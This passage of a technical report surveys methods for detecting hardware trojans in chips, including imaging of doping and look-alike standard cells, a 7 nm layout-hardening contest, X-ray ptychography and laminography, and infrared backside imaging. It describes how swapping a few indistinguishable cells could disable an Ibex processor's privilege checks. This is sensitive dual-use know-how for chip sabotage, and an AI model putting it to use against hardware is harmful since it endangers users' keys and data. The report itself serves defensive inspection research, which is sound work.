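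Engineers still use the technique to find manufacturing faults. When a chip is moved from the machine that mills away a layer to the microscope, it passes through air, and gas molecules stick to its surface. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026), a conference paper, addresses this problem with a single machine that does both the milling and the imaging.

### Where the sixteenfold cost comes from

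Sugawara and colleagues wrote that the contact layer is "at most" 16 times as expensive to image as a metal layer, measuring expense by the number of images, not money or time. Dubrova and colleagues cite them for the figure but omit "at most", writing that high-quality imaging of the contact layer costs 16 times as much. They conclude that detecting doping changes is extremely difficult in practice.

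At 1,500 times magnification, only one of the four combinations of region and well stood out. The researchers needed 6,000 times to tell all four apart. At four times the magnification, each picture covers a quarter of the width and a quarter of the height, so the inspector needs 16 times as many pictures.

The lower magnification, 1,500 times, is enough to detect some doping changes, and when it is enough, imaging the contact layer takes about as much effort as imaging the lowest metal layer. At this magnification, p-type regions in an n-type well stood out. Normal transistors in an n-type well have p-type regions, so a transistor with the wrong doping there would be visible. In a p-type well, the right and wrong types both looked black, so the inspector would need the higher magnification to tell them apart.

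Sugawara's group also estimated how many pictures a real circuit would need. An encryption core of about 15,000 gates, laid out in the same 180 nm process, would take 77 pictures at 1,500× magnification and about 1,230 at 6,000×, which is still a modest number for an automated microscope. A buyer who has the layout file knows where the encryption core and the random number generator are. Checking the doping of those blocks alone takes far less work than checking the whole chip, but it would miss a trojan elsewhere.

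The factor of 16 also applies to only one layer. If an inspector already photographs ten metal layers at the lower magnification, adding the contact layer at the higher one takes 16 times as many pictures as a single metal layer, which raises the total to 2.6 times what it was.

The ratio could be quite different for a modern chip. The finest metal wires in a 7 nm chip need much higher magnification than those in a 180 nm chip, so the contact layer might need little more magnification than the metal. But the contacts are also much smaller and closer together, and an experiment at 180 nm cannot show whether the differences in brightness would still be clear.

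### How similar two cells can look

A swapped cell can be harder to find than altered doping because its contacts may be identical to those of the original cell. In 2023, Puschner and colleagues missed three of the six replaced cells in their 28 nm chip. In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues published a new analysis of the same images to find out whether the poor images or the similarity of the cells caused the misses.

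They first removed as much noise as possible. For each cell type, their software picked 50 copies at random and shifted them to align as many contacts as possible. Two contacts counted as aligned if they were less than half the chip's minimum feature spacing apart. The software kept the contacts that appeared in most copies and discarded the others, which were usually artefacts. The average positions of the remaining contacts became the template for that cell type. The researchers then checked every template by eye and had to correct fewer than 10% of them.

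To compare two cell types, the software lays one template over the other and calculates a score:

score = 1 − (matching contacts / all contacts in the two cells)

In the researchers' example, two versions of an OR gate have 16 contacts in total, and 12 of them match. The matching share is 0.75, so the score is 0.25. Identical patterns score 0 and patterns with nothing in common score 1, so a lower score is better for the attacker.

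The full comparison covered only pairs of cells with the same width, because a cell of a different width would not fit into the gap. It also left out pairs with the same function, since swapping one OR gate for another does not change what the circuit computes. The matching shares in the table follow from the average scores.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.65 | 0.626 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
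| Average share of contacts that match | 35% | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| Pairs with identical patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Score of the most similar pair | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the tenth most similar pair | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

Most pairs of cells are easy to tell apart in all four libraries. But an attacker needs only one suitable pair, so the most similar pairs matter more than the average. At 28 nm, even the tenth most similar pair is almost identical.

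Nearly all of the closest pairs are logical inverses. Four of the five identical pairs at 28 nm are an inverter, which flips its input, and a buffer, which passes its input unchanged. The fifth is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are equal. The identical pair at 90 nm is also an XOR and an XNOR. The identical pair at 40 nm is a cell that supplies a constant 1 and a cell that supplies a constant 0.

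Dorschel and colleagues write that when two cells have identical contacts, nobody can detect a swap between them from the contacts alone, even with perfect samples and no noise. Cells with different functions must still differ somewhere else, for example in their gates or internal wiring. The researchers noticed subtle structural differences within some of these pairs but could not say whether an inspector could rely on them. The pair at 40 nm looked the same in every respect.

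Imaging the chip from the front, down to the lowest metal layer, would distinguish some of the similar pairs, such as an inverter and a NOR gate at 40 nm, but the researchers expected it to show little or no difference between the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nm. Front imaging would also be slower and more expensive, and the software would have to compare the outlines of metal shapes instead of the positions of dots. Imaging from the back with a stronger beam might also help, since Vashistha's group could make out features of the gates that way, but Dorschel's team worked only with the existing images.

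### Searching the 2023 chips again

The researchers also built a new detector from their templates. The 2023 software checked whether a cell looked enough like the type named in the layout file. The new software also compares the cell with the templates of other types and flags it if one of them fits better. This makes it less sensitive to noise, because a false dot in the image matches none of the templates, so it worsens all their scores about equally and seldom changes which fits best.

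The new detector found all 24 replaced cells in the four chips, including the three the original software had missed. The test did not include the added cells. False alarms fell on two chips, rose slightly on a third and rose enormously on the 65 nm chip.

| False alarms for replaced cells | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puschner and colleagues, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
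| Dorschel and colleagues, 2026 | 30 | more than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The 65 nm images contain many bright artefacts that the new software wrongly detected as contacts. Checking 5,000 cells at one minute each would take more than 80 hours. Dorschel and colleagues point out that on every chip at least one of the two methods finds all the replaced cells with fewer than 100 false alarms, so an inspector could use them together. However, they could pick the better method for each chip because they already knew which cells had been replaced. An inspector with an unknown chip would have to choose one method in advance or review the alarms from both.

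The new result is also weaker evidence than the original experiment, in which the searchers did not know where the changes were. Dorschel's team developed its detector on a dataset whose changes had been public for years. The sample is also small. Under the scoring formula from DARPA's TRUST program, six detections out of six show a detection probability of at least 72% at 28 nm, with 90% confidence.

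The red team had also chosen the 24 cells at random. The nine cell types in the five identical pairs make up about 9,600 of the 28 nm chip's 1.47 million cells, or 0.7%, so a random swap was unlikely to involve them.

The researchers therefore ran a harder test on the ten most similar pairs in each library. They took every copy of both cells in a pair, treated each as if the design called for the other, and counted how many of these swaps the software missed. At 90 nm the new detector missed almost no swaps except those within the identical pair. At 40 nm it could not tell the identical pair apart either, and it did poorly on one or two others. At 65 nm it missed up to about 20% of the swaps in eight pairs and about half in the other two. At 28 nm it missed most swaps in the five identical pairs but did much better on the other five. The earlier contact-matching method failed on all ten 28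 nm pairs.

Noise in the 28 nm images was a separate problem because a simple brightness threshold no longer picked out the contacts reliably. The team instead used a method that measures the range of thresholds over which each bright spot stays separate from its surroundings. Extracting the contacts took 20 hours on a laptop, compared with 1 to 2.5 hours for each of the older chips. Better images would shorten this step and reduce the false alarms, but they would not help distinguish two cells with the same contact pattern.

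### What an attacker could do with a few swaps

To test whether such swaps could do serious harm, Dorschel and colleagues laid out Ibex, a small open-source processor core, using the 65 nm and 28 nm libraries. Replacing three cells in the 65 nm version and two in the 28 nm version, with no new wiring, disabled the check that stops ordinary programs from performing privileged operations. Any program could then read protected memory, including encryption keys.

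The team confirmed the layouts in simulation but did not manufacture the chips. It could still judge how most of the cells would look because the 2023 images show cells from the same libraries. The 65 nm version is a less convincing example than the 28 nm one because, by the paper's own score, the 65 nm library has no identical pairs, even though the paper describes both versions as made from indistinguishable cells.

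This trojan also has no trigger, so the processor fails to enforce its privileges from the moment it is switched on, and a test program that attempts a forbidden operation would expose the trojan. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a version with a trigger would need many more replaced cells. Each extra cell has to be in a useful place and have a counterpart that the inspector cannot tell apart from it. An attacker can't choose freely among 1.47 million cells if fewer than 10,000 of them have an identical counterpart. Look-alike cells therefore suit small, always-on changes better than hidden triggers. Functional tests miss hidden triggers but have the best chance of finding changes that are always on.

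### Whether newer chips will be worse

Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart as transistors shrink. They reason that denser circuits force designers to use more regular layouts, with fewer ways to arrange the contacts.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that smaller transistors make cells look more alike comes from a single 28 nm library. The three older libraries show no such trend. Their average scores are almost the same, and the 40 nm library has the fewest very similar pairs of all four, even though its structures are smaller than those in the 65 nm and 90 nm libraries.

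The libraries may also differ for reasons unrelated to size. The dataset hides the manufacturers' names, and two companies can draw the same gate differently in the same process. A library with many strengths of inverter and buffer is also more likely to contain two that look the same. Dorschel's team mentions that Liu and colleagues studied a 55 nm library and found many similar cells but no identical patterns. This fits the idea that the choice of library matters at least as much as the process, though it adds only one library to the evidence.

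More data would be fairly easy to collect. Calculating the score requires only the positions of the contacts, which a designer can read from the factory's library files without imaging a chip. Companies that design chips at 7 nm or 5 nm already have these files, usually under confidentiality agreements. Comparing several libraries at each node would show whether the 28 nm result is typical.

### Barring the look-alike cells

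A designer who knows which cells look alike can avoid using them. Dorschel and colleagues tried this on the 28 nm processor by instructing the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. Each type comes in eight variants, so this took 72 instructions. The software built the same functions from other cells. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, signal delay by 0.047% and power use by 0.022%.

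The factory still has the barred cells in its library and can put them into the chip. But an inspector who sees their pattern of contacts will know that something is wrong, because no cell in the design should have it. This works only if the designer bars both cells in each look-alike pair. If the inverters stayed in the design, the factory could still replace them with buffers.

These overheads are very small, but they come from one small processor with an easy speed target of 50 MHz. At that speed, a signal has 20 nanoseconds to get through the logic, so the software can use plenty of slower alternatives. Designers of fast chips rely on a wide range of inverters and buffers to meet much tighter limits, so the ban could add more overhead to their designs. The ban also covers only the pairs with a score of 0. The next five pairs at 28 nm score 0.01, and telling those apart depends on good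 images.

The researchers would prefer factories to solve the problem in the cell library, by requiring each cell type to have a unique pattern of contacts. Requiring a larger minimum difference between patterns would let inspectors use faster, less precise imaging, but would restrict cell designers. Either way, someone has to act before the chip is made, so the method doesn't help a buyer who receives a finished chip from another company.

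### Closing the gaps in a 7 nm layout

Designers can also try to prevent added circuits by leaving no room for them. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, published in 2025 by Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, describes a contest that tested this idea on layouts for a 7 nm process, several generations newer than anything in the Bochum dataset. Four teams with 23 designers in total spent an estimated 3,240 hours hardening the layouts, and three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert trojans into them.

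The rules were stricter than in earlier research. A defence was valid only if the chip still met every timing limit and manufacturing rule. Neither side could use filler cells or spare cells, which designers include for late corrections. Filling the gaps with such cells offers little protection, because an attacker can remove them without affecting the chip's function and use the space. The defenders therefore had to arrange the working cells and wires so tightly that a trojan would not fit or would make the chip too slow.

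Even the best-optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. The organisers helped the attackers by telling them the timing limits and which memory elements held sensitive data. A real attacker in a factory might have to work out this information from the layout. The organisers also helped the defenders by returning the altered layouts to them for inspection. Knechtel and colleagues note that attackers can automate an insertion with the standard tools that engineers use for late changes, so the factory's tight schedule offers less protection than it would against manual work.

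The contest used only layout files, so nobody had to find a trojan in silicon. It covered only added logic, the kind of change the Bochum team detected most reliably. A tightly packed layout does not prevent a change in doping or a swap of two cells of equal width, because neither needs free space.

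## X-ray imaging in three dimensions: the Swiss Light Source experiments

X-rays pass deep into silicon and metal, unlike the electron beams used in teardowns, so an X-ray machine can image a circuit that is still buried. The image's resolution determines whether it would show a trojan.

Ordinary industrial machines use computed tomography, as hospital scanners do. They send X-rays through the sample from many angles, record the shadows and calculate a three-dimensional image. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine et al., 2026) gives the typical resolution of commercial machines as 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, which is enough to show solder joints and an extra die inside the package. Software can do some of the searching. *Cross-Domain Adaptation of Automated 3D X-Ray Defect Detection* (Wang, Chang et al., 2026) describes software that was built for high-bandwidth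 memory, the stacked dies next to an AI accelerator's processor, and then adapted to optical transceivers. It looks for manufacturing defects, not implants. X-rays can also miss added parts, as IHP found with the chips it hid on a laptop board.

The finest wires in an advanced processor are only tens of nanometres apart, and a commercial X-ray machine blurs them together. The X-ray team in DARPA's TRUST program achieved a resolution of 30 nanometres. The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, has since reached 4 nanometres with a method that computes the image instead of forming it with a lens.

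### How ptychography works

No available X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show such small structures, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Ptychography avoids this problem by recording how the sample scatters X-rays and computing the sample's structure from the scattering pattern. It needs coherent X-rays, whose waves are in step like those of a laser. The institute gets them from its synchrotron, the Swiss Light Source.

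The beam illuminates a spot a few micrometres wide. Waves that have passed through different parts of the circuit interfere, and a detector several metres away records the resulting pattern of light and dark. The sample then moves by less than the width of the beam, so the next spot overlaps the last, and the detector records another pattern.

Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, explain the principle of ptychography with a slit. Light passing through a slit produces bands whose spacing depends on the slit's width. Light from two tiny objects produces a pattern that depends on the distance between them but stays the same if both move together. If the objects are inside the slit, the two patterns combine into one that changes when the objects move, so it reveals where in the slit they are. In ptychography, the illuminated spot takes the place of the slit.

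If P is the wave in the beam and O describes how each point of the sample changes it, the detector records the following pattern when the beam is at position r_j:

I_j(q) = |F[P(r − r_j) · O(r)]|²

F is the Fourier transform, which splits the outgoing wave into its directions q. The detector measures only brightness, which is the square of the wave's height, so it loses the phase, the position of the wave's crests. Without the phase, a computer can't work directly backwards from one pattern to the sample.

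The overlaps make up for this loss. In a simple version of the calculation, the computer guesses O and calculates the pattern the guess would produce at one spot. It keeps the calculated phases, replaces the calculated brightness with the measured values and transforms the result back into an improved guess. Then it moves to the next spot. Any part of the circuit in two spots has to fit both patterns, and after many rounds the guess settles on an image that fits all the patterns. In *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023), each image took 200 spots and 1,000 rounds of a more refined calculation.

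The result is a flat picture with all the chip's layers on top of each other. *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-Ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) describes such a picture of a 110 nm chip that the institute had designed. The scan covered 500 by 290 micrometres in 70 minutes. The researchers could match parts of the picture to the design file, but they could not examine any layer separately. The half-period resolution was 40 nanometres, meaning that in the finest stripes they could distinguish, each line and each gap was 40 nanometres wide.

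To separate the layers, the researchers rotate the sample, take a ptychographic picture at each of several hundred or more angles, and combine the pictures into a volume by tomography.

### A cylinder from an Intel processor, 2017

For their first three-dimensional images of a modern processor, the researchers bought an Intel Pentium G3260, made in a 22 nm process, for about $50. They removed the package and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide, because the X-rays penetrated only about 30 micrometres and could not have crossed a whole chip from edge to edge. They rotated the cylinder in the beam and scanned it with overlapping spots 2 micrometres wide.

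The resulting paper, *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, reports a resolution of 14.6 nanometres in all directions. The images showed the connections in every layer, down to the transistors. They also showed flaws in the metal between layers and the roughness of the copper.

The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* acknowledges that preparing the sample destroyed the chip, although the X-ray measurement itself is non-destructive. It also points out that the researchers had to choose a region before they could image it. This is a problem for an inspector searching for a trojan, who usually doesn't know where to cut.

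### Laminography of a whole chip, 2019

In tomography, the sample turns around an axis at right angles to the beam, so a flat chip would be edge-on to the beam twice in every turn. Laminography tilts the axis so that the chip can spin in its own plane, like a record on a tilted turntable, while the beam always goes through its thin dimension.

USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) gives the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the chip as 61 degrees. The beam's path through a layer of thickness t is therefore t / cos 61°, or about 2.1t. For a chip 10 micrometres thick, the path is about 21 micrometres long, and it stays that length as the chip rotates about the perpendicular line.

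The institute spent about 15 months building a special microscope for this. The first sample was a chip made in a 16 nm process. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos recall in *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging* that the researchers marked the region of interest with a small platinum cross. They were disappointed not to see the cross in any of the flat pictures, but it appeared in a slice of the finished volume.

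Researchers at the Swiss Light Source scanned a chip at two levels of detail. The overview scan covered 300 by 300 micrometres at a resolution of 500 nanometres and took 30 hours. The detailed scan covered a circle 40 micrometres across at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. It took 60 hours and showed the wiring in every layer. An inspector can choose the detailed region after seeing the overview and return later to scan another.

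Because of the tilt, the beam never views the chip edge-on, so part of the information about depth is missing. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* notes that this leaves features in the depth direction ambiguous even after dense scanning. Horizontal gaps are affected most, so a wire cut in two should be easier to see than a via that stops just short of the wire above it.

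### Four nanometres, 2024

For several years after 2017, the institute's resolution hardly improved, whatever the researchers changed. Then they shortened the exposure, and the patterns became sharper. The X-ray beam was wobbling, which blurred the pattern during a long exposure just as a moving camera blurs a photograph. *High-resolution resolution X-ray tomography via burst ptychography*, by Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, reports movements of 20 nanometres, more than the width of the details they wanted to see.

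A single short exposure collects too little light, so the team took a burst of exposures at each spot, each lasting a few milliseconds. Software determined the beam position in each exposure and added together those with the same position. The resulting patterns were both sharp and bright enough.

Another obstacle was depth of field, the thickness of material that the calculation can treat as a single flat layer. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) explain in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that depth of field shrinks with the square of the resolution, so going from 19 to 4 nanometres makes it about 23 times smaller. The team used an algorithm from optical microscopy that accounts for how the waves spread inside the sample. This let them image samples at least ten times thicker than the usual limit.

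The sample came from a commercial chip made in a 7 nm process. *Researchers detail revolutionary new x-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips*, published by Tom's Hardware, identifies the chip as an AMD Ryzen processor. The 4-nanometre resolution was enough to study individual transistors. An engineer quoted in the article said that transmission electron microscopes still show detail four or five times finer, but they can see through only 10 to 30 nanometres of material, compared with up to 5 micrometres for the X-rays.

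The scan collected 14,000 resolution elements per second, 170 times the earlier rate. That earlier rate appears to be from the scan that set the previous record of 7 nanometres on a small volume. It can't be from the 2019 laminography, which already collected several thousand elements per second.

A resolution element appears to be a cube whose sides equal the resolution. The detailed 2019 scan covered a disc about 4 micrometres thick, or 740 million cubes with 18.9-nanometre sides. Collecting them took two to two and a half days, or 3,400 to 4,300 cubes per second, which is close to the institute's round figure of 5,000. The 2024 scan took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). At 14,000 cubes per second, it would have collected about 2 billion cubes with 4-nanometre sides, which fill 129 cubic micrometres. That volume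 is consistent with the size of the sample, a piece less than 5 micrometres wide that the researchers cut out with a focused ion beam.

### Whether the chip stays intact

In 2017 and 2024 the researchers destroyed the chip before the X-ray measurement began. The 2019 chip kept its full width, but laminography still requires a thin sample. At the 61-degree tilt, the beam would cross about a millimetre of silicon in a die of ordinary thickness. If the beam falls to 37% of its strength every 30 micrometres, only about one photon in 10^15 would get through.

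More energetic X-rays penetrate further, but researchers still thinned the chip in recent experiments. *BeST* (November 2026) tested a new way of calculating the three-dimensional image directly from the diffraction patterns. The researchers exposed the die of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller, thinned it from the back, and scanned it at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg with X-rays of twice the energy used in Switzerland.

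The processor in an AI accelerator also sits on solder bumps and a thick package, which would block the beam. The inspector would have to remove the die and thin it, and could not put it back into service. Laminography leaves the wiring intact, so the inspector loses no layer to uneven grinding and can look at the same place again. Aidukas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that X-rays can image fully intact dies, but they described imaging a chip in operation as a future possibility. For now, X-rays are an alternative to tearing down a few sampled chips, but they don't let a buyer check every chip before using it.

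### How long a whole accelerator would take

A large AI processor covers about 800 square millimetres. If the transistors and wiring are 10 micrometres deep, their volume is 8 billion cubic micrometres, or 1.25 × 10^17 cubes 4 nanometres on a side. At 14,000 cubes per second, scanning them would take about 280,000 years.

Coarser images take much less time, partly because they contain fewer cubes and partly because each cube needs less light. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) predicted that a beam 10,000 times as intense would improve the resolution from 19 to 2 nanometres in the same scanning time. This implies that making the resolution n times finer takes roughly n^4 times the exposure. Going from 4 to 20 nanometres would then cut the time by a factor of 5^4, or 625, to about 450 years.

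Actual scans give similar results. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022) describes a scan of a 16 nm chip at Argonne National Laboratory that covered 25 by 93 micrometres in 12.5 hours. The table scales this scan and the Swiss scans up to 800 square millimetres. The last three rows are scaled by area, on the assumption that the original scan depth would be enough.

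| Scan | Detail | Amount covered | Time taken | Time for 800 square millimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Light Source, 2024 | 4 nm | 129 cubic micrometres | 40 hours | 280,000 years |
| Swiss Light Source, 2019, detailed | 18.9 nm | 1,260 square micrometres | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
| Argonne, 2022 | 14 nm (width of a 3D pixel) | 2,340 square micrometres | 12.5 hours | 490 years |
| Swiss Light Source, 2019, overview | 500 nm | 90,000 square micrometres | 30 hours | 30 years |

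The overview scan was slow for its low resolution, producing about 200 three-dimensional pixels per second, compared with 40,000 for the detailed scan. Coarse scanning saves less time than the theory suggests unless the rest of the instrument also gets faster.

Brighter sources would help more. When Physics Today reported the 4-nanometre result, the Swiss Light Source was undergoing an upgrade due for completion in 2025. The upgrade could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour, and the 280,000 years to 7,000. Holler and Odstrcil's group thought that a better synchrotron, a wider range of X-ray wavelengths and more efficient optics could together increase the useful light 10,000-fold. A 4-nanometre scan would still take 28 years.

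The same group predicted that such a source could scan one square millimetre at 50-nanometre resolution in under 30 hours, or an 800-square-millimetre accelerator chip in less than three years. Levi and Aeppli predicted a scan of one square centimetre at 250-nanometre resolution in under 30 hours. At that rate the accelerator chip would take ten days, but the scan would show only the wide upper wiring.

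IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set a more ambitious target in its RAVEN program. According to ISI's *In the News*, the aim was to image a square centimetre in 25 days at a resolution below 10 nanometres. Meeting that target to a depth of 10 micrometres, using 10-nanometre cubes, would require imaging about 460 million cubes per second, 33,000 times the Swiss rate of 2024. An accelerator would still take 200 days.

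Levi, who worked on the Swiss experiments, told USC Viterbi in 2024 that a few upgrades would leave "no real barrier" to offering the reverse engineering of chips as a service. A year later, Aidukas and colleagues, including Levi, wrote that such X-ray methods lacked the throughput for large-scale chip inspection. They proposed speeding up the scans by exploiting the chip's layered structure, but their assessment of throughput is a better guide to what an inspector can do today than Levi's 2024 remark.

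Zooming in on one block makes the work manageable at Argonne's speed, which would cover 0.1 square millimetres in about 22 days. The 4-nanometre scan would need 35 years for the same block. But that block is only 1/8,000 of the accelerator. An inspector with a trusted layout can pick out the most sensitive blocks. Without a layout, the inspector has to choose from the overview, which wouldn't show a trojan made of only a few cells.

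### Laboratory instruments without a synchrotron

Synchrotrons are large shared facilities, so a chip manufacturer can't count on getting a result the next day. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Sandia National Laboratories therefore built an instrument about 1.65 by 1.3 metres and 2 metres tall, which fits in an ordinary laboratory. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope*.

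An electron microscope's beam hits a platinum film, 100 nanometres thick, on the back of the chip and produces X-rays in a spot about 100 nanometres wide. The X-rays spread out through the circuit and cast an enlarged shadow on a detector. The magnification is the distance from the spot to the detector divided by the distance from the spot to the circuit. In the latest version the distances are 256 millimetres and about 10 micrometres, so the circuit is magnified about 25,000 times.

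Some electrons pass through the platinum and create X-rays deeper in the sample, which would blur the shadow. The original instrument filtered out those X-rays with 240 superconducting sensors that measured the energy of each photon. It imaged wires 160 nanometres wide in six layers of a 130 nm chip, but it was slow because the sensors detected few photons. *A tabletop x-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (2022) describes an array of 1,000 sensors.

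In February 2026 Fonseca and colleagues reported a much bigger gain from a commercial detector with more than four million pixels. They scanned the same circuit in just over 10 hours and collected 40 billion photons, compared with 1 billion in about 240 hours for the earlier scan (210 hours in another passage of their paper). The new images again showed the 160-nanometre wires, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. The team estimated that less than two hours of data would have been enough.

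The detector viewed the circuit from only a 78.5-degree range of angles, so the depth resolution was worse than the sideways resolution by a factor of 1 / sin(78.5° / 2), or 1.6. Fonseca and colleagues expect a better electron microscope to double the resolution. That would bring it to around 40 nanometres, which is still too coarse for the finest wires of a 7 nm chip.

The scan covered roughly 25 by 10 micrometres. Scanning 800 square millimetres would take about 3,700 years at ten hours per scan, or about 730 years at two hours. The instrument is better suited to finding a fault whose approximate position an engineer already knows. The sample also needs heavy preparation. The researchers ground away the upper wiring until six layers were left and thinned the silicon to 8.6 micrometres.

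### Comparing the volume with the layout

For the 2019 chip, Holler and Odstrcil's group had the layout file. They used a brightness threshold and image processing to separate metal from insulation in part of the lowest metal layer, and confirmed that the wires were connected as the file specified. Then they replaced a small area of the file with a false pattern of wires, much as the Bochum team later altered its files. Software found the mismatch automatically and could detect wrong patterns and missing metal. The group gave no detection probability or false-alarm rate, so the test shows only that such a comparison is possible.

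The newer X-ray studies concentrate on speed and resolution. Fonseca and colleagues had the design file of their circuit but used it to judge the quality of their images. *A Step Toward Automation in Failure Analysis* (Limbecker, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries and the microscope maker Zeiss, looks more closely at how to compare a chip's images with its design. The engineers built their three-dimensional image with an ion beam that shaves off thin slices and an electron microscope that photographs each new surface. This destroys the sample, but comparing the resulting image with the design poses the same problem as it does for one made with X-rays.

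The researchers knew that a wire in the lowest metal layer had a break. The software first had to stretch the layout to fit the real wires, but too much stretching could bend the layout around the break and hide it. Neither the average brightness of corresponding slices nor their correlation revealed the break, because ordinary mismatches outweighed it. The software found it by checking only the places where the layout has metal, to see whether the image showed metal there too, but this also raised some false alarms.

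This method ignores any metal that is not in the layout. That is a sensible way to reduce noise when a factory is looking for broken wires, but it is a serious gap in a search for trojans because the software would miss an added wire.

Using the layout to speed up the scan creates a similar risk. Holler and Odstrcil's group suggested that using design files could reduce the number of angles needed, and the Argonne team sharpened its images with a neural network trained on images of similar chips. Software that fills gaps in the data based on the design or similar chips may show the intended wire where the factory made a different one. NIST's software avoids this by using no prior knowledge of the circuit, but it needs more data.

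### Doping and other changes X-rays can miss

X-rays show metal best, so a fine enough scan should reveal added wires, rerouted connections and extra cells. It might also distinguish some of the cells that looked alike in the Bochum images, by showing their gates and internal wiring. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Trojans made by changing a chip's doping are a clear exception to the claim in Levi and Aeppli's article that no hardware trojan can hide from laminography. Ptychography distinguishes materials mainly by their electron density. A phosphorus atom has 15 electrons and a silicon atom has 14, so even heavy doping, at one dopant atom per 242 silicon atoms, changes the electron density by only about 0.03%. With boron, which has five electrons, the change is about 0.3%. By comparison, copper's electron density is several times that of the insulation around it.

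Holler and Odstrcil's group said the same microscope could detect doping by fluorescence, but showed no doping image. X-rays make atoms emit X-rays whose energies identify the element, so a detector could in principle show which regions contain phosphorus. Boron is particularly hard to detect because its X-rays have so little energy that a thin layer of silicon absorbs them. An inspector who suspects altered doping would still need a teardown and a method such as passive voltage contrast.

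## Infrared inspection through the back of the chip: Andrew Huang's method

Infrared light can reach the circuit of a working chip soldered to its board, whereas researchers had to cut or thin the chip before the X-ray experiments. Infrared shows much less detail than X-rays or an electron microscope, but it lets buyers check the chip they are going to use, not just a sample that the inspection destroys.

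Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an engineer who designs open-source hardware, wants ordinary owners to be able to inspect their chips. Huang (2023) described how to photograph a chip's circuit with a slightly modified consumer camera. He calls the method IRIS, for "infra-red, in situ". It is unrelated to DARPA's IRIS program, so this report uses the name "infrared in-situ inspection" instead.

### Why infrared light passes through silicon

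Silicon absorbs photons that have enough energy to free an electron from its bond, about 1.12 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so this limit corresponds to about 1,107 nanometres. Visible light has wavelengths below about 700 nanometres, or at least 1.77 electronvolts per photon, and the silicon absorbs it long before it reaches the circuit. Silicon only weakly absorbs photons with slightly more than 1.12 electronvolts, so it becomes transparent gradually as the wavelength increases. Huang puts this change between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres.

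The sensor in an ordinary camera is also made of silicon and has to absorb light to detect it. Huang chose a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres, at which enough light gets through the chip and the sensor still registers some of it.

The light has to come from the back because the metal layers on the front block the view of the transistors (University of Florida, *Lecture 18 Optical Inspection Principle*, 2021). In a chip mounted face down, the back is already on top. The light passes through the silicon, bounces off the contacts and the lowest metal, and returns the same way. Some packages have a lid over the die. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, cooled one such chip in a household freezer and pried off the lid with a knife. They did not need to thin or polish the silicon.

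### How much detail a lens can show

Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so two points that are too close together merge into one. The smallest distance a microscope can resolve is about

d = λ / (2 · NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For a lens in air, NA is always below 1. With a very good NA of 0.8 and a wavelength of 1,050 nanometres, d is 656 nanometres. Adato, Uyar and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging*, use a stricter formula, with 0.61 in place of ½, which gives about 750 nanometres for a similar lens.

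A solid immersion lens is a silicon hemisphere that the inspector presses against the back of the chip. Light travels 3.5 times slower in silicon than in a vacuum, so its wavelength shrinks from 1,050 to 300 nanometres. The lens raises the maximum numerical aperture (NA) to 3.5, which reduces d, the smallest distance the microscope can resolve, to 150 nanometres.

Huang gives the height of a standard cell at 28 nm as 0.8 micrometres. The 28 nm chip in the Bochum experiment averaged one cell per 0.66 square micrometres, so a typical cell was about as wide as it was high. A large AI accelerator has around 100 billion transistors on 800 square millimetres, or 125 per square micrometre. A gate with four transistors therefore takes up roughly 0.032 square micrometres, equal in area to a square 180 nanometres wide. The table shows how many cells fit into the smallest square that each lens can resolve.

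| Lens | NA | Finest detail | Average cells at 28 nm | Four-transistor gates in an accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical 10× microscope lens | 0.3 | 1,750 nm | 5 | 96 |
| Very good lens in air | 0.8 | 656 nm | 0.7 | 13 |
| Solid immersion lens, theoretical limit | 3.5 | 150 nm | 0.03 | 0.7 |

At 28 nm, the very good lens shows a cell as little more than a single dot. A solid immersion lens could show some structure inside the cell. On the accelerator, even that lens would show a small gate as just a dot.

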